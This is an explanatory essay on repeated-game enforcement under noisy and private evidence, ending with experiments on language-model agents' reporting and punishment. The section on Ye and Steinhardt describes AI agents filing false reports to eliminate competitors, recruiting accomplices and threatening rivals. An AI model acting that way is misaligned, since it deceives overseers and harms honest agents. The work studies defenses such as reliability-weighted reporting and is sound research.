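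### Warnings and graduated sanctions

False positives are a reason to give an agent only a warning for its first apparent violation. The warning must still make the agent's future worse by enough to deter a first violation, because a warning with no consequences lets every agent with a clean record break the rules once without punishment.

If the enforcer warns an agent at the first flag, then fines it and clears its record at the second, the fine must be larger. When violations are flagged with probability 0.8, compliance is flagged with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the minimum fine that deters agents with a clean record rises from 1.43 to 4.44. A compliant agent is fined once every 20 rounds on average instead of once every 10, but each fine is about three times as large. Its discounted average payoff from a clean start is still 2.86, so the warning delays fines without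 reducing the agent's overall loss from false positives. Over the long run, fines average 0.22 a round, compared with 0.14 if the enforcer fines every flag.

Graduated sanctions can reduce what compliant agents lose to mistaken fines when the agreement limits the size of a fine. Suppose the log produces strong evidence against 50% of violators and 5% of compliant agents, and weak evidence against another 30% of violators and 5% of compliant agents. Without a limit, the enforcer should act only on strong evidence and charge 2.22. If fines are capped at 2, fining only on strong evidence is not quite enough to deter violations. The enforcer does best to charge the full 2 for strong evidence and add a fine of 0.4 for weak evidence. Compliant agents then receive an average of 2.88, compared with 2.89 without the cap.

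### People who punish on noisy evidence

In the calculations so far, agents punish exactly as much as they need to, but people in experiments do not. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, put 339 students into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student could keep 20 points or contribute them all, which gave every group member 10 points. A contribution therefore lowered the student's own payoff by 10 points and raised the group's total by 10.

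In half of the treatments, the students saw correct records of what the others had done. In the rest, the records of non-contributors were always correct (p = 1), but a contributor's record wrongly showed no contribution 10% of the time (q = 0.1).

Students in some groups could then punish each other. With regular punishment, each point a student spent took 3 points from another member, up to that member's earnings in the round. With strong punishment, each point took 6, even if the total exceeded those earnings. In both cases, a student could spend up to 5 points on each of the others. The table shows averages per round.

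| | Contribution, correct records | Payoff, correct records | Contribution, noisy records | Payoff, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were correct, stronger punishment led to higher contributions and higher payoffs. Contributions also rose when records were noisy, but regular punishment lowered payoffs overall. The extra contributions were worth about 2.8 points per student, while the students lost about 5.8 points to the punishments they gave and received.

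Ambrus and Greiner describe the fall in payoffs from 22.0 to 19.1 as significant, but their test comparing group averages gives a p-value of 0.319, so the difference may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that noise lowers payoffs when regular punishment is available (p = 0.024), and that strong punishment yields higher payoffs than regular punishment when records are noisy (p = 0.033).

The noise itself cannot explain these losses. Punishers could have made contributing worthwhile by spending 4 points to take 12 from each student whose record showed no contribution. If everyone had contributed and the group had punished in this way only those wrongly recorded as non-contributors, students would have averaged 28.4 points. Instead, students who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Regular punishment also changed the behaviour of actual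 non-contributors less than it did when records were correct.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, likewise found that people punish even when they are unsure what others have contributed. According to Ambrus and Greiner, the study varied the amount of noise over fewer rounds and also concluded that punishment can leave a group worse off.

Groups may do better if they decide together whom to punish. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), members voted on each punishment, which required a majority. This led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than individual punishment, whether or not contributions were observed with error, mainly because voting reduced the punishment of members who had contributed and so tied punishment more closely to conduct.

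Giving one member the sole power to punish had a weaker effect. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that this ended the punishment of cooperative members but didn't increase cooperation. These experiments measure how people react to unfair punishment, and software agents may react differently.

### Paying for better evidence

The parties can pay someone to check noisy evidence instead of accepting it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that buy text or code from an AI provider. The provider may secretly use a cheaper model than the one it promised, and the customer sees only the output. A quick check, such as measuring an answer's length, costs almost nothing but is unreliable. A review by a person or another model is more accurate but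 expensive. Under the paper's contracts, the customer decides after the quick check whether to pay for the review, and then pays the provider according to the results.

Inspection can cost as much as it saves. In one example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. A quick check reveals nothing, and a full inspection costs 1. To get good work, the customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, so it gains nothing overall.

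In the running game, suppose that an inspection costs k and always reveals the truth. The enforcer inspects only the agents it has flagged, charges each of them for the inspection, and adds a fine of 2 if the inspection confirms a violation. If violators are flagged with probability 0.5 and compliant agents with probability 0.3, a compliant agent averages 3 − 0.3k and a violator averages 3 − 0.5k. The fine therefore deters violations, and compliant agents never pay it, although they pay for an inspection 30% of the time. A compliant agent does better under this scheme than under burned fines, where it averages 1.5, if k is below 5.

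Inspecting flagged agents is generally worthwhile if an inspection costs less than 1/(p − q), the fine the enforcer would otherwise have to charge based on the noisy evidence alone. Inspection adds little if compensation is possible, because noise then causes no waste. Inspection is most useful after an alarm that does not identify the violator.

An enforcer that inspects a random half of the flagged agents and doubles the fine still deters violations, at half the inspection cost. In theory, it could keep inspecting less often and raising the fine until inspection cost almost nothing. Saig and colleagues find the same in their model, where the customer can promise ever larger payments after ever rarer inspections. There is no best contract in that model, because one with rarer inspections is always cheaper.

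They consider this unrealistic and propose two restrictions. Either the customer cannot commit to how often it will inspect, or the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one. Under either restriction, a best contract exists, and random inspection still never makes the customer worse off. The commitment problem also affects agents that have to inspect each other. If everyone complies, an inspection finds nothing, so an agent that pays for it would rather skip it. Once the others expect this, they can safely break the rules.

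Saig and colleagues also prove that finding a good contract is computationally hard in general. It is easy if the provider has only a few models to choose from, or if the two checks are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the best contract rewards the provider for at most one combination of results. In tests with question-answering and coding tasks, contracts that could adapt to the quick check did better than those that could not.

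Random inspection also helps large groups, where checking everyone in every round would be impractical. Suppose an enforcer accurately audits one of N agents, chosen at random, in each round and permanently excludes any violator it finds. An excluded agent gets 1 a round instead of 3, so it loses 2δ/(1 − δ) in present value, where δ is the discount factor. Since a violator is audited with probability 1/N, the threat deters it only if N is at most 2δ/(1 − δ). The largest group this allows is 18 agents when δ is 0.9 and 198 when δ is 0.99.

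Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove a much more general limit in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. If the number of agents, multiplied by 1 − δ, grows much faster than the amount of information in the signals, no scheme can make agents do much better than if they ignored the future. If the information grows slightly faster than this product, random audits are enough for a folk theorem. A marketplace that doubles its number of agents therefore needs about twice as much evidence per round to enforce the same rules, unless the agents become more patient.

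## Private observations and false accusations

When a public alarm sounds, every agent learns at the same moment that a punishment is due, even if the alarm is false. Many agents have no such common signal. In the database example, each firm may have only its own log of slow responses, which the other firm cannot read. Game theorists call it private monitoring when each agent has evidence about the others' conduct that nobody else sees. An agent that finds a violation in its log does not know whether anyone else has noticed it. If it punishes the offender, the others may mistake the punishment for a new violation.

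### One wrong reading

Suppose A and B play the running game without the punishment stage, and each violates the rule for one round whenever its log shows a violation by the other. Both comply in round 1, but A's log wrongly shows a violation by B. All later entries are correct.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | complies | 3, 3 |
| 2 | violates, to punish B for round 1 | complies | 4, 0 |
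| 3 | complies | violates, to punish A for round 2 | 0, 4 |
| 4 | violates, to punish B for round 3 | complies | 4, 0 |

The agents keep taking turns and average about 2 each instead of 3. With a public alarm, both would have violated in round 2 and complied again from round 3.

It is also unclear why A should punish B. Suppose each log shows a violation with probability 0.8 if the other agent violated and 0.1 if it complied, and errors in the two logs are independent. If A expected B to comply in round 1, it will attribute a violation in its log to error. Having complied itself, A also still thinks that B's log is clean with probability 0.9. A would believe the same if its own log were clean, so its best action in round 2 is the same in both cases. If that action is to comply, A ignores its log, and B can violate without consequences. After a public alarm, by contrast, each agent expects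 the other to violate, so its best action is to violate too.

### Punishing out of indifference

The agents can avoid this problem with a plan that makes complying and violating equally good for each of them. Suppose that while B is complying, it switches to violating with probability x each time its log records a violation by A. While B is violating, it switches back with the same probability each time its log records that A complied. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the right value of x is about 0.10.

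A then averages 2.86 if B is currently complying and 1.29 if B is currently violating. If B switches to violating, this reduces the present value of A's payoffs by about 14.1. If A violates, it gains 1 now but raises the probability of an entry in B's log by 0.7, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.10 × 14.1, which is also about 1. The gain and loss also balance while B is violating. A is therefore indifferent between complying and violating whatever B has seen, so it is willing to follow the same plan towards B. Game theorists call such plans belief-free, because neither agent has to guess what is in the other's log.

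If both start by complying, each averages 2.86, which equals the best average they could get with a public alarm of the same quality. The plan works for discount factors of at least 0.48. Its weakness is that indifferent agents have no positive reason to follow it. If the agents are slightly wrong about the error rates or each other's patience, one action becomes better than the other.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves a far more general result for two players. If each player can receive enough different signals, the folk theorem holds for almost all signal probabilities, without any communication or public lottery. An earlier working paper, Sugaya (2011), covers any number of players but uses the guarantee that applies when opponents cannot randomise. That restriction makes no difference in the running game, because B can hold A to its guarantee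 without randomising. Like the other folk theorems, Sugaya's covers exploitation as well as fair agreements.

### Private evidence as a shared secret

With three or more agents, private evidence can also lower the guarantee. In the server example, B and C could hurt A more if they shared a coin toss that A could not see, and evidence that B and C share but A cannot see can serve the same purpose.

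*When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to the minmax payoff?* (Gossner and Hörner, 2006) examines this. In its main example, two lovers each go to a bridge or a cottage, and a chaperone guards one of the two places. The lovers succeed if they both pick the unguarded place. As in the server example, their chance of success is 1/4 if they randomise separately and 1/2 if they can secretly coordinate.

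Coordination is possible even if everyone observes everyone else almost perfectly. Suppose each lover receives a notice of what the others did in the last round, and the notice is nearly always correct. It comes in two versions, and both lovers get the same one, chosen at random. They can go to the bridge after one version and to the cottage after the other. The chaperone's notice has only one version, so the chaperone cannot predict where they will go. B and C could do the same with a request number that appears in both their logs but not in A's.

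A public signal can also help the lovers. If it reveals only whether they picked the same place, then after a match the lovers know which place it was but the chaperone does not, so the lovers can go there again. If they use this method in every second round, their chance of success in those rounds rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

Gossner and Hörner prove that A's guarantee keeps its ordinary value if, given everything A has seen, each opponent's evidence, including its own past actions, looks to A independent of the other opponents' evidence. This condition always holds with perfect monitoring. With only two agents, A's opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so A's guarantees in the running game do not change.

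If A sees nothing, its opponents may be able to coordinate secretly even when their evidence is only very weakly linked. Patient opponents can count a rare shared event over a long period and treat an above-average count as heads in a shared coin toss. But if A can tell its opponents' actions apart well enough from its own evidence, its guarantee stays close to the ordinary value however patient they are, because A finds out what they have coordinated on before they can collect enough new shared secrets.

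### Punishment that spreads through a community

Agents that cannot recognise each other can still punish violations by treating everyone worse. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies this in a community whose members are paired at random each round and see only what happens in their own pair. An agent complies until a partner violates the rule, then violates it with every later partner. Those partners do the same, so the violations spread and eventually reach the agent that started them. An agent cannot escape this punishment by changing its name, because the others punish every partner regardless of name.

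In the running game, an agent in a community of two complies if its discount factor is at least 1/3. The minimum rises to about 0.54 with four agents and 0.65 with eight, because defection takes longer to spread back to the agent that started it.

But the victim of a first violation may not want to spread it. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, the victim thinks that at most one other agent is infected, so it can slow the collapse by continuing to comply. Kandori's plan is credible if an agent loses enough by complying against a violator, but in a large community the required loss is implausibly large. With four or six agents in the running game, the infection spreads so fast that a victim always does better to join in. With eight, a victim with a discount factor above about 0.98 would rather keep complying, so the plan fails for the most patient agents because they care too much about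 preserving cooperation in the community.

Glenn Ellison solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, and everyone then complies again. With eight agents and a discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of amnesty is enough. Because a punishment has only a 95% chance of continuing after each round, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, which is within the range where the plan works.

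Ellison also showed that patient agents do not need the draw. They can split the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as the first and rounds 2, 12, 22 as the second, and punish a violation only within the game where it occurred. Moves in each game are then ten rounds apart, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.90.

Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's plan, one mistaken observation eventually ends all compliance. Ellison's equilibrium with public draws still achieves compliance most of the time if accidental violations are rare and independent. Pei notes that a few agents that always violate are a harder problem, because an agent that has met several of them may see no point in complying after an amnesty. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* finds that, within a certain class of equilibria, punishing failures only with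 some probability is best. Even then, welfare falls as the evidence gets noisier or the gain from a violation grows.

Spreading defection works as a punishment in the prisoner's dilemma partly because defecting also raises a player's immediate payoff. Pei contrasts this with a market in which buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer that has met one bad seller still expects the next seller to be honest, so refusing to trust that seller would only lower the buyer's own payoff. According to Pei, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem in large, patient communities by delaying the punishment. By the time cheated buyers have to refuse, they expect bad behaviour to have spread so far that their own refusal makes little difference.

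The threat of general collapse also gives agents a reason not to report violations. An agent that says it was cheated reveals that it is about to start violating, so its partner will violate first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite two papers with findings of this kind. They add that specialised enforcers make an accidental collapse less likely, because collapse then requires mistakes by both an enforcer and an ordinary member.

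Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities in which each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates by fixed rules. Labels let agents direct punishment at the violator, but somebody has to provide the information the labels contain.

### Making private evidence public

If agents announce what they have seen, they turn private evidence into a public record and can again coordinate their punishments. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that secretly cut prices, where each firm must guess at its rivals' discounts from its own sales. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily reveal their observations, and prove folk theorems for these equilibria. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem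 for three or more players who threaten to return to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Aoyagi (2005) points out that both models assume public and simultaneous reports. Agents that report one after another could adapt their stories to earlier reports.

*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to firms that have agreed to share security information. Each firm has only its own assessment of whether the others are sharing. The paper shows that the theorem's conditions hold here, so patient firms can sustain the agreement by also sharing their assessments.

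Compte finds that making honest reporting worthwhile can itself cause losses, and that delaying the reports reduces the losses from deterring violations. The delay works as it does with a public alarm. In the running game, suppose A reports only every third round, and accuses B only if A's log showed a violation in all three rounds. Compliant agents then average 2.95 instead of the 2.86 they get with reports every round, but the burned fine rises from 1.43 to about 143. Private logs suit this scheme because B cannot read A's log, so B never learns partway through the three rounds that it is safe to violate.

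Later work relaxed the conditions. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) requires only free communication and evidence that distinguishes each agent's actions from one another. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) proves a folk theorem under weaker conditions than Kandori and Matsushima's. In its equilibria, following the plan is strictly better than departing from it, so the result does not depend on indifferent agents following the plan.

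### Who can confirm an accusation

In large groups, the network of contacts determines who can check a report. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies agents that see only their own payoffs. An agent whose payoff drops knows that one of its neighbours broke a rule, but may not know which one. If it suspects either J or K, another agent that deals with J but not with K can tell which one did it, because its own payoff will have dropped only if J is guilty.

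The third agent could lie, so Laclau's plan also requires violators to confess afterwards. A confession by the real violator exposes the lie. If K deals with only one other agent, outsiders may be unable to tell whether that agent's accusation is true. The plan then punishes both the accuser and the accused.

Laclau proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other. A team in which each member's pay depends on everyone's effort fails this test, because nobody can clear one colleague but not another. A circle of five members passes if each member's pay depends only on its own effort and that of the two members beside it.

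In Laclau's model, agents can send messages to anyone. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) lets agents see their neighbours' moves but talk only to those neighbours. The folk theorem then holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one agent is removed. In such a network, no single agent can stop news of a violation from reaching the others.

### When accusations pay

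These theorems depend on giving agents the right incentives to report, which a simple compensation clause fails to do. Suppose B must pay A 1.43 whenever A reports a violation, and A must pay B on the same terms. If both reported honestly, this would deter violations without waste. But A receives 1.43 for an accusation whatever its log contains, so it does best to accuse B in every round, and B does best to do the same to A. The payments then cancel out and no longer depend on conduct, so both agents violate the rule and get 1 each.

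The agents can remove the reward for lying by ensuring that an agent's report never affects its own payoff. If nobody receives the fine, A has no reason to lie, and compliant agents average 2.86. If there is a third agent C, B can pay the fine to C so that it isn't wasted. But A has no reason to be honest either. C could bribe A to accuse B, and if A and B compete for customers, A gains when B is fined. A can also threaten to report B unless B pays.

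Requiring corroboration makes lying less profitable. Suppose C also keeps a log of B's conduct, and B pays A only if both A and C accuse it. If both are honest and their logs err independently, they jointly accuse a violator with probability 0.64 and a compliant agent with probability 0.01, so the smallest payment that deters violations is about 1.59. By accusing a compliant B in every round, A would collect this payment in 10% of rounds instead of 1%, and its gain from lying would fall from 1.29 a round without corroboration to 0.14. If C also receives a share of the payment and both agents always accuse, B pays in every round even if it complies. Two copies of one model might arrive at this strategy without communicating.

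Penalties for false reports can also deter honest agents from reporting. If nobody breaks a rule, every accusation of breaking it is false, even when the accuser is honest. Suppose instead that B malfunctions and breaks the rule in 5% of rounds. When A's log shows a violation, the chance that B really broke the rule is still only 30%. If an inspector punishes A for every false accusation and doesn't reward it for correct ones, A does best never to report.

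The inspector must therefore also reward true reports. An agent with an entry in its log will report if the reward is more than about 2.4 times the penalty. An agent with a clean log will stay silent if the reward is less than about 85 times the penalty, because its accusation would be right only about 1% of the time. The range is wide, so the inspector does not need to know the error rates precisely.

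Without an inspector, the agents can use C's report to check A's, but only if the two logs tend to contain the same errors. If the errors are independent and B always complies, C's log shows a violation with probability 0.1 whatever A's log shows, so A's incentive to accuse B doesn't depend on its own log. Suppose instead that network faults often affect both logs, so C's log shows a violation 60% of the time when A's does and about 4% of the time when A's is clean. If A gains 1 when C confirms its accusation and loses 1 when C doesn't, it expects to gain 0.2 by reporting a violation in its log and to lose about 0.9 by inventing one. Honest reporting is then strictly best for A, provided C is honest. But if both accuse B in every round, they always confirm each other and collect the reward.

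### False reports by language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language-model agents use a power to report each other. They built three simulated environments, each with its own written rules:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise different products on one platform. In each round, 64 simulated users each vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid such things as deceptive claims.
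- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery closes for good if the stock falls below 100. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

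A run lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, agents could report others, with a reason. If the mechanism removed an agent, that agent earned nothing more. Half the agents in each run were meant to be compliant and half to be violators.

Ye and Steinhardt created violators from the model Qwen3-Next in two ways. They fine-tuned some (trained the model further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the environments or to reporting. In these runs, they fine-tuned the compliant agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code. They gave each of the other violators one of three prompts. The first contained an instruction to win at all costs, the second added a hint that enforcement could remove rivals, and the third contained an explicit instruction to use reports to remove them.

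Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken the rules. It read each agent's last three rounds, including written reasoning that the other agents could not see. If it found a clear violation in any of those rounds, the agent counted as a violator for the whole run. This method depends on the written rules giving a clear answer and the judge finding it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the judge on 81–89% of agents. The judge missed 20–24% of the violators that the stronger model found, so some reports that counted as false may have been true. Both judges are language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

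In the first experiment, a single report was enough to remove an agent. Although instructed to follow the rules, the fine-tuned violators broke them far more often than compliant agents did. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the violators also filed many false reports, and the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Some violators wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent to eliminate a competitor. A few used private messages to recruit others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a rival. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern after the same training.

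In the fishery, most of the fine-tuned violators' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains votes if any competitor disappears, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of agents that deplete the stock. Fishing agents also see everyone's catch, while a chatbot agent sees only its last opponent's answer, so better evidence may also have contributed. A difference in the number of violators is a less likely explanation, because the judge found violations by 56% of chatbot agents and 55% of fishing agents in the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to test it.

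The prompted violators filed false reports despite having good evidence. In the fishery, even those told only to win at all costs did so far more often than the fine-tuned violators. Reports removed so many agents that these runs ended within three rounds. In the other two environments, the prompted violators filed false reports nearly as often as the fine-tuned agents only if the prompt hinted at the tactic.

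### Reliability scores

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this naive mechanism with four others:

- Checked asks a very small language model to verify each report and removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- Backfire also removes the reporter if the verifier does not confirm the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the verifier steps in once the total reaches 2/3.
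- EscRepVote works in the same way, but each further false report takes more true reports to offset than the last.

If the verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the scores are

RepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

EscRepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. One false report lowers the score to 1/2 under RepVote and to 1/3 under EscRepVote.

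An agent can try to cover its false reports with true ones. Under RepVote, it needs two true reports for each false one to keep its score at 2/3, so 100 of its 300 reports can be false. Under EscRepVote, the first false report takes 6 true ones to offset, and the first ten take 330 in total, so at most 9 of its 300 reports can be false. This calculation assumes the verifier makes no mistakes and the agent acts alone.

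The table shows how well each mechanism separated violators from compliant agents, averaged over eight runs. A score of 2 means roughly that the mechanism removed twice as large a share of the violators as of the compliant agents, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Environment and type of violator | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
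| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
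| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against most agents that set out to misuse reports, because their own false reports got them removed. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake or whose correct report the verifier rejected. Against fine-tuned violators in the chatbot environment, it did worse than random removal. In the marketing environment with agents told to win, it removed about as many violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

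EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and only gives that agent's later reports less weight. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, which makes it the safest choice for platform operators who do not know what kind of violators to expect. In 8 of the settings, it also used less of the verifier's computing time than Checked, because reports from unreliable agents often did not trigger a check.

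Small differences in the table may be due to chance. A separate test, with four runs per setting, varied the factor of 3 in the EscRepVote formula. When agents in the chatbot environment were told to win, factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7 gave scores of 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this pattern to variation between runs.

The experiment was also a better measure of how well the mechanisms filter reports than of how well they deter lies. Agents could see who had been removed but got no direct feedback on whose reports the verifier had confirmed or rejected. An agent that lost influence through false reports therefore had little chance to learn that honesty would have served it better.

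## What language-model agents do with punishment rules

Economists have studied punishment among people with public goods games. In one common version, four players each get 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less in later rounds, unless they can pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses data from experiments by Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and colleagues, and puts people's average contribution in the last round at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. But some people also punish those who contribute a lot, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that this antisocial punishment varies between societies. Punishment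 gives people less reason to contribute where antisocial punishment is common.

Language-model agents could differ from people in two ways. They might not write punishment into their rules, and having the option to punish might not change what they do.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write their own rules in three simulated environments. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025.

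- In the gridworld, two teams gather materials for building projects. Agents can attack each other and steal.
- In the public goods game, each agent gets 10 tokens a round. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally. An agent can also spend 1 to 3 tokens on punishing another, who loses 3 tokens for each one spent.
- In the trading game, agents swap goods to complete private goals.

Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that was doing worst. In the public goods game, this was the poorest agent.

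The groups started without rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group adopted those that won a majority. Niranjani and colleagues compared these groups with groups that had no rules and groups that had to follow rules from an evolutionary search. In the search, the same model repeatedly wrote and revised sets of rules, and a program tested each set in the simulation and favoured the highest-scoring ones.

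In 30 runs of deliberation, ten in each environment, no group proposed costly punishment. Groups instead adopted penalties that the system was supposed to impose, in 29 of the 30 runs according to a run-by-run table but in about half according to the accompanying text. One gridworld group's rules would cut an agent's share of resources by 5% if it missed its quota and assign a mentor to first-time offenders. A trading group threatened agents with removal after repeated warnings. The simulation did not carry out any of these penalties.

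The search found costly punishment in the public goods game. Its best rule set was: contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round, and announce that you will contribute 10.

Niranjani and colleagues scored each run as follows:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

They then repeated the public goods game with lower multipliers, without changing the evolved rules. The table shows the average scores.

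| Multiplier | No rules | Rules from deliberation | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value. Agents that all contribute everything get 7.5 tokens a round each, while those that keep everything get 10. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't, so they went from the best-scoring condition to the worst. Agents in the deliberating groups knew the multiplier and could adapt. In the gridworld, the evolved rules again beat deliberation. In the trading game, the three conditions scored about the same.

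The evolved punishment rule probably contributed little to these scores. Because the overseer removes agents along the way, a group whose surviving agents always contribute everything scores 0.475. The groups with evolved rules scored almost exactly this, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The instruction to contribute everything may have been enough for agents that tend to follow instructions. Niranjani and colleagues did not test the rules without the punishment clause, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the instruction.

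### Why no group proposed costly punishment

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. The 29 groups that adopted penalties are evidence against this, since they were willing to cut a member's resources or even threaten it with removal. However, none of them proposed that a member should give up some of its own resources to punish another.

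The prompts may explain part of the difference. The prompt for the search described free-riding and listed the punishment action, including what an agent gives up to use it. The printed prompt for deliberation includes neither. Its questions are whether any rules are unhelpful, why agents are being eliminated and how to balance survival with productivity. The search also received a score for each set of rules and had 30 rounds to improve them, while agents in the public goods game had four rounds of proposals and could not debate them. The same model wrote both kinds of rules, so it was able to write a punishment rule under other conditions.

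The evidence is also weaker than the total of 30 runs suggests, because only the ten public goods runs had an action designed for punishment. If groups proposed costly punishment in one run out of four on average, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

Another possible cause is the model's training data. The adopted rules resemble office policies, with quotas, warnings, mentors and improvement plans. In the organisations that write such policies, managers impose the penalties, and employees do not pay to fine their colleagues. A model trained on these documents may copy that arrangement. Testing this would require other models, and Niranjani and colleagues used only one.

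The evolutionary search doesn't always produce punishment either. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) had already used it in a 40-turn version of the gridworld. The best rules were to deposit resources immediately and not to attack anyone. They scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules to be helpful, harmless and honest. Attacks lowered the score in this game, so the search would have tended to select against rules that made agents harm each other.

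Agents can write sanctions into their rules when they have the means to enforce them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), agents that share a fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws that pass run automatically and can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points.

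This advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. This is better evidence of reluctance to punish than the missing proposals in the public goods game, because the agents had thought of the sanction and rejected it. But expulsion under fatal scarcity is a far heavier sanction than a fine, and agents that accept fines might still refuse to expel members.

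### How often agents punish, and whom

Agents may punish even if their rules do not mention it. Scores at a multiplier of 1 suggest that this happened in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues. At that multiplier, the pot pays out exactly what the agents put in, so contributions cannot change a group's total wealth. Punishment is the only listed action that can lower it. Groups without rules lost about 13% of their wealth, deliberating groups lost 2.5%, and groups with evolved rules lost almost nothing.

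Niranjani and colleagues report zero conflict in all of these runs, and their appendix defines conflict as the share of tokens agents spent on punishment. But the published scores are slightly lower than zero conflict would produce, by about as much as punishment on this scale would lower them, so the agents probably did punish each other. If so, deliberating groups did better than groups without rules at this multiplier only because they punished less. The overseer may have encouraged the punishment, since an agent could avoid being the poorest by making a rival poorer.

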